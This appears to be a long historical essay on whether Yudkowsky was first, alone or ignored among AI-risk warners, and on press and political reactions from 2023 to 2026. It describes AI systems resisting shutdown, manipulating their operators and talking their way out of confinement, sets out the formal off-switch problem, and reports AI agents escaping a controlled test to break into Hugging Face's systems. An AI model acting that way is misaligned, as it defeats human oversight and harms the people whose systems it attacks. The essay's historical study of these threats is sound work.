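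Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came much closer to the alignment problem. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener argued that such machines work faster than people can follow, so by the time anyone understands a mistake, it may be too late to stop it. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner by making more than it could sell. A machine that learned strategy from war games could achieve a winning score even though the country was lost. Wiener wrote that people therefore have to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

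Bostrom's paper-clip factory is a larger version of Wiener's bottle factory. But Wiener worried about machines that act fast and follow instructions literally, and he thought the human brain would stay ahead of them at some level for a long time. Yudkowsky fears a machine that is ahead of humans at every level and can foresee that its makers will try to correct it.

Muehlhauser quotes I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes, predicting in 1959 that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". Good said it would end either in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He had published a large part of Yudkowsky's argument twenty years before Yudkowsky was born.

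By 1970 Good had also seen why people might not be able to switch the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and advise paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. Good wanted an association to study the matter and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

Good differed from Yudkowsky mainly in his eagerness to see such a machine built. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The problem of control, which takes up half a sentence there, has occupied most of Yudkowsky's career. According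 to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, Good estimated in 1962 that such a machine would probably arrive by 1978 and cost about $500 million, which he called "cheap at the price".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, was gloomier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called the physical extinction of the human race "one possibility" and added that it might not be the scariest. He doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman machine confined, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its guards would eventually give them "helpful advice" that also set it free. He thought that building in strict rules would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous models. Laws against building such machines would only ensure that "someone else will get them first". Vinge put some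 hope in tools that make people more intelligent.

Yudkowsky openly acknowledges his debt to Vinge. He recalls reading a passage by Vinge when he was young and knowing at once that "this was how I would be spending the rest of my life". He now demands a worldwide ban, though Vinge thought bans of that kind were useless.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked people to give up robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology before an arms race began. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in Wired in 2000, he warned that these technologies were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". Intelligent machines were only one of the three dangers he described, and he offered no theory of how to make them safe. But his position was closer to Yudkowsky's current view than Yudkowsky's own position was at the time, because Yudkowsky co-founded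 an institute that same year to build an intelligent machine.

Yudkowsky underestimated how much others had written. In January 2006 he said that, as far as he could tell, "there are no existing major works to cite". *Creating Friendly AI*, his long 2001 text, could have cited more than thirty relevant works, including three by Good.

### Company on the mailing lists

The Extropians' mailing list started in 1991. Muehlhauser says its members developed many ideas that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others later published. He also says the early discussions were private by agreement. A reader found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the archive, but the first years are still missing, so nobody can establish from the public record who raised which danger first.

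Most members were hopeful. In The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode about the movement's origins, Max More recalls thinking early on that AI "might be competitive with us". The group proposed merging with the machines rather than fighting them. The episode lists Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, among the participants. Peter Thiel posted there too. When Yudkowsky started SL4 in 2000, several of the same people joined, including Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Ben Goertzel.

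Of them, Bostrom matters most to the claim that Yudkowsky was alone. He joined the Extropians in 1995. In a 1997 paper he asked whether anyone could program a superintelligence to be good, and whether it could outwit people who had taken strict precautions. A year later Hanson invited 34 people, including Yudkowsky, to comment on Vinge's essay. Bostrom replied that it was a mistake to think a sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and choose some worthier goal. He wrote that it might instead see its sole purpose as turning the matter of the universe into park benches.

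In 1998 Yudkowsky still believed that a mind more intelligent than any human's would also have better morals. Bostrom was therefore at least two years ahead of him on this central point, which partly supports Michael Vassar's memory of who said what first. But Bostrom was much less alarmed than Yudkowsky later became. He thought that a superintelligence would have the wrong values only if its makers made "a serious mistake", and he found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build the park-bench machine.

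The others were company of different kinds:

- Hanson had worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA, and in 1994 and 1998 he published papers on the economics of AI and of computer copies of human brains. He took the subject as seriously as Yudkowsky did, but he expected slower change and saw conflict with machines as one more conflict between generations.
- Goertzel was trying to build AGI himself. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Later he proposed a global "AI Nanny" to delay the singularity until people understood it better.
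- Legg took part in the Extropian discussions, but his best-known warning is the talk he gave in 2009, just before he co-founded DeepMind.

Yudkowsky had plenty of people to talk to but very few colleagues. For years the Singularity Institute did little more than support his own research, and Bostrom didn't found the Future of Humanity Institute until 2005. "Alone" fairly describes his position from 2000 to about 2004 if it means that hardly anyone else worked on the problem full time.

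### When Yudkowsky changed his mind

The Last Invention turns Yudkowsky's change of mind into a single dramatic moment. The presenter calls the young Yudkowsky "the original accelerationist" and plays recordings in which he tells audiences that nothing matters more than making AI. It then jumps to the present, where a speaker says Yudkowsky "suddenly realized" nobody could control AI.

The dates don't fit. The presenter puts these Silicon Valley talks in about 2001 or 2002, but the institute moved to the area in 2005 and held its first Singularity Summit in 2006. By then Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for years. His texts suggest a slower change:

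- 1996 to early 2000: In "Staring into the Singularity" and "The Plan to Singularity", he wants superhuman intelligence as soon as possible.
- June 2001: In *Creating Friendly AI*, he warns that the first self-improving AI could have "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He still wants to build it, but it has to be friendly.
- 2004: In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", he asks whose wishes such an AI should carry out. His answer is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together, wherever their wishes agree.
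- 2006: He writes "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his classic statement of the danger, while the institute's official mission is still to create a friendly AI.
- 2023: In TIME, he calls for a worldwide halt to large training runs.

Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, says it is unclear exactly when the institute stopped trying to build advanced AI and turned to the safety problems. Yudkowsky regards most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete. He was warning about AI by 2001, but his appeal in TIME for everyone to stop came 22 years later. Early listeners heard him say both that AI might be deadly and that he hoped to build it, so they had less reason to be frightened than readers of the 2025 book.

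### Who listened before 2015

Yudkowsky found an audience early. In the year he turned 19, Hanson asked him to comment on Vinge, in a discussion that also included the novelist David Brin. Two years later, Brian and Sabine Atkins backed his institute. Bostrom became an adviser to the institute after 2004, and Thiel donated $100,000 to it in February 2006.

The annual summits gave the institute access to business leaders and academics. In 2008 two chapters by Yudkowsky appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press book that Bostrom co-edited. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers wrote in a long paper on the singularity that the argument for it "is one that we should take seriously". By 2012 Yudkowsky's novel was, according to his colleagues, the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction in the world. His readers and contacts by then included Legg, Greg Brockman and Dario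 Amodei.

Governments and most academic AI researchers paid Yudkowsky little attention. Even people who worried about other catastrophes could dismiss the whole subject. Burden quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who in *Our Final Century* placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

The institute was partly responsible for this neglect. Yudkowsky and several colleagues worked on technical problems from 2005 to 2007 but published almost none of the results, partly because they didn't want to help anyone build AGI before it was safe. Academics therefore had no chance to read most of this work. In March 2012 the institute expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers that year than it had from 2001 to 2011.

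People who say that Yudkowsky was ignored often mean that nobody did what he asked. The Last Invention accurately says that he has made his case in person to some of the most influential people in technology and has failed to convince them to stop, which means that they heard him out rather than ignored him.

### Failed forecasts and an untested argument

Yudkowsky's clearest forecast, the one about nanotechnology that Shariatmadari cites, failed in 2010. Good, who warned earlier, also got a date wrong. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge, another earlier warner, said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast still has about four years left.

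The nanotechnology forecast should lower a reader's confidence in Yudkowsky's judgement and is a good reason to distrust his figure of 99.5%. He predicted then, as he does now, that a new technology would bring sudden change and the end of humanity, and he seems to have been similarly confident. By 2017, when he spoke to Clarke and Eddy, he had stopped giving dates for superintelligence, which was more honest but also made him harder to prove wrong.

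Good's timetable was wrong, but that doesn't refute his idea of an intelligence explosion, which has to be judged on its merits. The same is true of the argument Yudkowsky now relies on, that a superintelligence could have almost any goal and would resist attempts to change that goal. Burden credits much of that argument's published form to Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

Critics can challenge this argument before a superintelligence exists. Burden questions the common assumption that an advanced AI will act to maximise the expected value of some measure of success. Humans, the most generally intelligent species known, plainly don't behave that way. If advanced AI systems are as muddled as humans, they may not pursue one goal relentlessly enough to be so dangerous.

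*Machines of Loving Grace* raises a problem for the intelligence explosion. Computer chips improved at a steady exponential rate from 1971 to 2014, but by the end, sustaining that rate took about 18 times as much research effort. Becker makes this point against Kurzweil, and it also applies to Good. Each generation of AI might be harder to design than the last, which would slow progress. A defender can answer that AI systems would supply the extra effort. We don't know which effect would be stronger, and the history of chips can't settle it because people did most of that research.

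Many experts accept a weaker version of Yudkowsky's warning. Shariatmadari cites a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Among those who had thought about the question a lot, it was 9%. Those estimates are high enough to make the subject serious, but far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty. His own prediction, that a superintelligence would kill everyone, can't be tested until somebody builds one.

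### How the retellings treat the four claims

The table covers works that tell the story of Yudkowsky or his movement. It excludes Khatchadourian's profile because its subject is Bostrom, and *Genius Makers* because Yudkowsky is a minor character in it. "Qualifies" means a work accepts part of the claim, or raises it and leaves it open. "Omits" means it takes no position. Several marks are judgement calls.

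| Retelling | First | Alone | Ignored | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and Eddy, *Warnings* (2017) | Omits | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Chivers, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) | Qualifies | Denies | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Becker, *More Everything Forever* (2025) | Denies | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| Metz, "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion" (2025) | Omits | Denies | Denies | Omits |
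| Roose, profile of Yudkowsky (2025) | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), with MIRI's own history | Qualifies | Qualifies | Asserts | Asserts |
| Transformer, review of their book (2025) | Omits | Omits | Asserts | Asserts |
| The Last Invention (2025) | Qualifies | Denies | Qualifies | Omits |

Only Becker rejects all four claims. He follows the idea of machines designing better machines from a 1932 story by John W. Campbell through Isaac Asimov and Good to Vinge. He calls Kurzweil "the public face of a movement" and shows that its ideas are popular with some of the most powerful people in technology. "Denies" is a slightly generous mark under "First", because Becker's chapter is more a history of the hope for a singularity than of the fear of one. A reader could accept all of it and still think Yudkowsky was early to see the danger.

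The Last Invention traces today's worry about AI to the Extropians as a group and plays a clip in which Yudkowsky himself credits Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion. This largely undercuts the claim that he was alone and weakens the claim that he was first. The presenter does say that Yudkowsky "arguably" did more than anyone else alive to start a countermovement. The presenter then has Nate Soares and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, argue that the danger is real, but doesn't say whether they are right.

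None of the eight describes Yudkowsky as "first" or "alone". Even MIRI says only that it was "among the first". Readers who come away with the full lone-warner story probably inferred it from profiles that are mostly about one man.

### The case for Yudkowsky as a founder

A better defence of the story concedes that Yudkowsky wasn't first but still gives him much of the credit. Turing, Wiener, Good, Vinge and Joy raised the danger and then mostly went back to their other work. Yudkowsky made it his job, broke it into problems and found people to work on them. Good had asked for an association in 1970, and the Singularity Institute, founded thirty years later, has a good claim to be the first organisation set up mainly to do what he wanted.

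The off switch is one example of what this added. Good had told a clever story about a machine that chooses its own operators. Soares and colleagues turned the difficulty into a formal problem, which Burden summarises. Suppose designers give an AI a shutdown button and decide how much value it places on someone pressing it. If the value is too low, the AI will try to stop them from pressing it. If it is too high, the AI will act so that they have to press it. If the value is set so that the AI doesn't care either way, it has a reason to take large risks and then force a shutdown unless things turn out extremely well. This result gives researchers a precise problem to solve, which Good's story did not, but it doesn't show that real systems will behave this way.

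Yudkowsky also recruited Marcello Herreshoff, Nick Hay and Peter de Blanc, who worked with him on technical problems between 2005 and 2007. In 2009 his blog posts on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, led to a workshop and then to a mailing list for researchers.

Bostrom has an equal claim to much of this. Burden treats both men as the leading figures of the period when speculation became more rigorous. He says that research and funding grew quickly only after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the success of neural networks, which owed nothing to Yudkowsky. But Bostrom meant his book to collect about a decade of work from both men's institutes, so Yudkowsky deserves some credit for its influence.

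In 2012, LessWrong readers were arguing about how to describe Yudkowsky's role. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an earlier part of Muehlhauser's history, had a section headed "Eliezer Yudkowsky". One reader "laughed out loud" on reaching it, thought it premature to elevate him to "the pantheon of history", and suggested summarizing his contributions to thinking about AI risk instead. That was good advice, because those contributions don't depend on his having been first, alone or ignored. Research on AI risk could also be worth doing even if his forecast of certain death is wrong.

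## What press coverage did for the warning

In 2023 the press began to bring Yudkowsky's warning to people who had never heard of him, and a popular book and social media later spread it further. Not everyone who heard it took it seriously. In March 2023, reporters laughed at the warning in the White House briefing room. In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress were promoting plans to regulate AI within days of a very similar warning from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just quit Anthropic. By then AI systems had also broken into other companies' computers, so publicity alone doesn't explain the different response.

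### A TIME article and a White House briefing

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign. In TIME the same day, he wrote that a six-month pause was better than none but that the letter understated the danger.

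Yudkowsky's own proposal went much further. A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, named after the article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, quotes the main passages. He wanted governments to ban large training runs indefinitely and worldwide, with no exception for their own armed forces. They would close the big computer clusters, track every graphics processor sold and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. He thought they should be willing to destroy a cluster "by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built one, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to stop the training runs.

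The article also contained part of the lone-warner story. Yudkowsky complained that he had struggled for 20 years to make the AI industry listen. Business Insider's coverage of the article similarly introduced him as a researcher who had been warning about AI for over 20 years, and Slashdot's *'Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down'* repeated that he was "widely regarded as a founder of the field".

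The next day, at a White House briefing, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about both the letter and the article. According to the transcript held by The American Presidency Project, he began with the letter, saying that a thousand of "the world's smartest people" wanted the government to regulate AI. Jean-Pierre gave an ordinary policy answer, citing the blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights" that the administration had released the previous October. Doocy then quoted an unnamed expert from MIRI who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". People laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She thanked him "for the drama", and a reporter returned to the case of an American journalist detained in Russia, calling it "a little more serious topic".

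Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified the expert as Yudkowsky. Other outlets treated the exchange as comedy. Asher's (2023) Independent report, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, and Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* both led with the laughter. The single expert got the headlines rather than the letter with more than a thousand signatures, which had received a dull answer. But Yudkowsky had also made the more alarming claim, and Doocy had delivered it for effect.

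Insiders disagreed about whether this attention was good for them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader compared the briefing to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials and television presenters make light of an approaching comet. Another feared that the article would alienate people who took alignment seriously but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. A third was excited that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter.

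One forum member sent the article to four friends who had no connection with effective altruism or AI. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone but thought it made sense to slow down drastically, given what experts believed. The second wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Four people are too few to generalize from, but their reactions suggest that a reader can reject Yudkowsky's tone, or miss a step in his argument, and still want more caution. In LessWrong's thread of the same title, one commenter had noticed in recent weeks that people could discuss things that had been off limits not long before. Another doubted that the message would reach a wider audience, since it hadn't convinced everyone on LessWrong.

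*Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public and experts assess risk, reports that over the following months the question of extinction came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, before the British government held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023. There was also a backlash. An editorial in Nature told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks, and the Washington Post described extinction as a "purely hypothetical risk".

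The TIME article probably deserves only a small share of the credit for all this. Hinton's departure from Google and the Center for AI Safety's statement, which heads of AI companies also signed, came the same spring. A government that wanted to take the subject seriously could cite them without defending the article's position on airstrikes.

### A book and a bill in Congress

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave Yudkowsky and Soares much more space to make their case than a magazine article had. It also reached people with very different politics. On The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now*, two of the magazine's staff question Soares about the book at length. Its most important convert appears to be Representative Greg Casar of Texas, the Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

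The evidence that the book converted Casar comes from thezvi, the newsletter of the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He writes that Casar became worried about extinction "directly from" the book, and that this prepared him and others to react to the events of summer and autumn 2026. Mowshowitz presents the story as proof that "Eliezer Yudkowsky's methods work". The story is plausible but not well established, because his account is second-hand and reports good news for a cause he supports.

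Casar's policy resembles the one Yudkowsky set out in TIME. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI, pause the development of the most advanced systems until a federal regulator has written safety rules, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee them. Casar also wants an enforceable treaty with China. He told NPR, in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), that whoever crosses the finish line in the AI race falls off a cliff.

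Casar's warning also differs from Yudkowsky and Soares's. He says he doesn't want to halt all AI development, and he would model a treaty on Cold War arms agreements. When NPR asked him what superintelligence was, he called it an "AI superweapon" that could defy commands to switch off and might develop nuclear weapons. This is easier to explain to voters than an AI that kills people because it has other uses for their atoms. But it also changes the argument, because many people would try to keep a superweapon out of the wrong hands, while Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can safely have one.

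The book alone doesn't seem to have reached most members of Congress. Soares told Matt Stieb of Intelligencer, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Then, in September 2026, he planned to meet one representative in Washington, and about six came through the room, "frantically asking a bunch of questions". They wanted to know how much time was left and what they should do. Soares had the impression that they were asking for the first time, a year after his book came out.

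### The resignation that went viral

Coxon posted seven messages on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and he left before any of his shares vested.

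Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly supported him, though they could easily have dismissed him as a junior employee with a grievance. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next morning that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) quotes one Anthropic researcher's estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI would eliminate all humans in the next decade.

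The posts passed 100 million views within about three days. Sanders and the singer Sheryl Crow were among those who responded, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. The headline of Solender (2026) was *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Ted Cruz, the Republican who heads the Senate Commerce Committee, told the television programme The View that "this is scary stuff", according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

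The heads of the AI companies joined in on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but points out that Amodei's plan still involved building the technology. Reuters, in a chronology carried by the Cyprus Mail, calls the resignation "the turning point", and Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits it with drawing public attention to AI safety. Perrigo was writing for TIME, which had published Yudkowsky's appeal three and a half years earlier.

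*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they are spending so much money. That could help explain why the chief executives spoke up, but it is a poor explanation of why Coxon did, since he gave up his shares and no longer works for either company.

By mid-September the coverage had changed what politicians talked about but had not produced a law. Hindustan Times reported little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass the first federal rules for AI models. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only help China.

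### One warner or a thousand signatures

In late July, a few weeks before Coxon resigned, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies, insiders like Coxon, signed a letter calling for a mechanism to slow AI development. Ghaffary gives this letter one sentence in a long article that presents Coxon's resignation as the event that brought the subject to the mainstream. The Reuters chronology leaves the letter out, although it includes other events from that summer.

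Two articles written in the days after Coxon's posts can't show that the press prefers one warner to many. They will naturally be mostly about Coxon, and they don't show how much coverage the letter got when it came out. The press may still have that preference, since a reporter can interview one person, describe what he gave up and ask what he will do next, which is much harder with a thousand signatories. The 2023 briefing fits this explanation too. A fair test would count the stories that the same outlets ran in the first week after each event.

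Even that test would have trouble isolating the effect of having a single warner:

- The messages were different. The employees asked for a mechanism, while Coxon said that AI could kill everyone within a few years.
- The timing was different. On 3 September OpenAI had launched its Astra model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", after admitting that it was finding its systems harder to control. The public had also learned of more break-ins by AI systems since July.
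- View counts on X measure how far a post spread there, including through shares by celebrities and politicians. They don't measure press coverage.

By 13 September, the blogger paddo had counted 169 million views for Coxon's posts, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts received when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Leike was also a lone insider leaving with a warning, and he was far more senior. The count is paddo's own, but if it is even roughly right, being a lone warner cannot explain why Coxon reached so many people.

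Coxon's position as an employee may have mattered more. "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher," Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, told the Hindustan Times. That is surely an exaggeration, but Coxon did have an advantage over Yudkowsky because he had helped build the systems he was warning about and his former colleagues could confirm his account.

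Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* notes that Coxon accepted his departure would not slow the race by itself and presented it as one more insider's voice among many. Journalists still put him at the centre of the story, much as Chivers gave a large part of his book to Yudkowsky while crediting a group.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

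Critics of the warning have long worried that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They ran the first in February 2024 on 3,000 Americans, the second in May on 3,000 people, half of them British, and the third in June on 4,800 Americans.

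Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in answers would come from the subject and not the writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

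The existential headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe. Compared with the control group, ratings were 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

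The results for distraction were mixed. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, it lowered their rating of how much such harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, which just missed statistical significance after correction. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more cautious claim than the one in their paper's title.

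This is good evidence against the idea that a reader has a fixed amount of worry to share out. It is weaker evidence against the broader complaint, which is also about journalists, politicians and funders with limited time and money. A newspaper that gives its front page to extinction has less room for stories about biased software, even if its readers would worry about both. The experiments also measured how five headlines affected people who answered questions straight away. They did not test the effect of weeks of coverage, or whether one named warner is more persuasive than a group.

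Hoes and Gilardi cite one study of press coverage, by Roe and Perkins, for the finding that alarmist coverage of AI often raises existential themes. Roe and Perkins examined British news headlines about ChatGPT in 2023, so readers were seeing such themes in the news well before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book.

### Polls and break-ins

In autumn 2026 the pollster David Shor reported, in figures quoted by Mowshowitz, that AI had gained as much importance to American voters in one week as in the whole previous year. Shor found that 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses within five to ten years. Yet AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, so it seems that many voters who think AI might threaten humanity's survival still care more about other issues.

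Polls on policy need similar caution. While promoting his bill, Casar told WYSO that about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% opposed it, citing a poll from Data for Progress, a progressive think tank. Few voters have had reason to think about the drawbacks of such a ban, so support might weaken once opponents campaign against it.

These figures don't show that a warner changed anyone's mind, because AI systems' own actions were also in the news. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (programs that can carry out long tasks without supervision) escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed more such incidents.

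Several politicians acted on these events before they had heard of Coxon. Common Dreams' *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify* reports that Casar and 18 other Democrats asked for the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath about the break-ins. On the same day, Sanders demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development. After Coxon resigned, a bipartisan group of House members called for urgent legislation. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, they named the Hugging Face attack as the turning point, although their leader, Don Beyer, also mentioned the growing warnings from people inside the companies. According to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, Coxon wrote that incidents like the attack had made it easier for American AI companies to agree on a slower pace.

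The timing is the best evidence on the other side. The attack took place in July and OpenAI's part in it soon became public, but the rush of proposals in Congress came in the days after 8 September. Shor's figures may also support this view. If his week was the one after Coxon's posts, voters moved at least as much in those few days as in the previous year, which included the Hugging Face attack. But that week also brought Amodei's essay, support for it from his rivals and a public quarrel with the president, so the figures don't isolate Coxon's effect.

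The attack and the warnings seem to have persuaded politicians of different things. Lawmakers who wrote about the break-ins discussed hospitals, banks, critical infrastructure and national security. Extinction seems to have become a common subject in Congress only after insiders warned that AI could kill everyone. According to an observer quoted by Mowshowitz, senators at a later hearing on rogue AI knew the details of the Hugging Face attack, and one asked whether to make it illegal for AI to improve itself. They expected future systems to do much more damage and cost lives, but not all of them were ready to talk about the end of humanity.

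## How people inside AI safety tell the story now

Journalists get much of their account of the early warnings from people who work in AI safety, and those people read what journalists write about them. When a forum reviewer and a newspaper journalist both credit Yudkowsky with starting a field, either could have got the idea from the other. Dates help trace the source of three common claims: that he founded the field, that he inspired the leading AI labs, and that his TIME article started public concern about extinction.

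### Where three common statements came from

People inside the movement were giving Yudkowsky a special place by 2012, when Muehlhauser's history of AI risk had a section named after him and a LessWrong reader protested. By March 2023 the press was describing him as a founder. Slashdot's phrase was "widely regarded as a founder of the field", which implies that other people already held this opinion. Few people outside AI safety had any opinion of him before 2023, so the press probably got the idea from insiders.

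Later versions go further. Penguin UK's page for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls Yudkowsky "the founder of the field of AI alignment research", though he was one of several. Penguin correctly calls him a co-founder of MIRI, but the opening of Roose's profile, which Currier (2025) reposted on an ethics blog, calls him "the founder", leaving out Brian and Sabine Atkins. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* describes him as deeply influenced by Vernor Vinge and as the father of the rationalist movement, which is easier to defend because the movement grew up around his essays and website.

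The statement about the labs has a clearer source in Altman's post of 3 February 2023. Altman runs a lab and doesn't belong to the AI safety community, so his post is testimony from the industry. Newsletters reproduced it that year, and Roose quoted from it in September 2025. The next month, Watkins (2025) called Yudkowsky one of the key figures behind the "intellectual underpinnings" of the AI industry in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, an essay for the New Statesman. Altman's claim was narrower and concerned the interest of some founders, the funding of DeepMind and the decision to start OpenAI.

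The third statement also appears on Penguin's page, which says that the TIME article is "largely responsible for sparking the current concern" about human extinction. Publishers usually write such notes with the author's help or approval, and this one gives no evidence. Other accounts of 2023 give different causes. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, which introduces a podcast with Soares, mentions the open letter calling for a pause and the "godfathers" of AI who travelled the world giving warnings. An insider's post, *today might be my last birthday*, says that the scientists' statement on extinction, the endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Hinton's departure from Google now make it easier to get people's attention.

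By September 2026, even TIME had published an article, by Perrigo, that credited Coxon's resignation with putting AI safety in the spotlight. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* did the same. Both articles explain a later burst of attention, so they don't refute Penguin's claim about 2023, but they make it hard to give one article most of the credit for people's concern now.

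| Statement | Earliest insider source | Earliest press source | Who repeated whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| He founded the field | 2012: a section of Muehlhauser's history bears his name | March 2023: Slashdot | Probably the press repeated insiders |
| He inspired the leading labs | February 2023: Altman's post, from the industry | 2023: Smoking Robot | The press repeated Altman |
| His TIME article started public concern | Undated: Penguin's author note for the 2025 book | None found | No sign that journalists repeated it |

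Each date shows only that somebody had made the statement by then. Insiders also talk on private mailing lists, on Twitter and at parties, so an older source could turn up for any of the three statements. The evidence so far suggests that the first two spread from insiders and the industry to the press. The third seems to have appeared almost only in the book's own publicity.

### One year after the book

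On 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) celebrated the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a LessWrong post that repeated the book's title and added "One Year Closer". They offered readers 1,000 free e-books "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". They recalled that the book was an instant bestseller and had won praise from the television host Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. In January, Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress.

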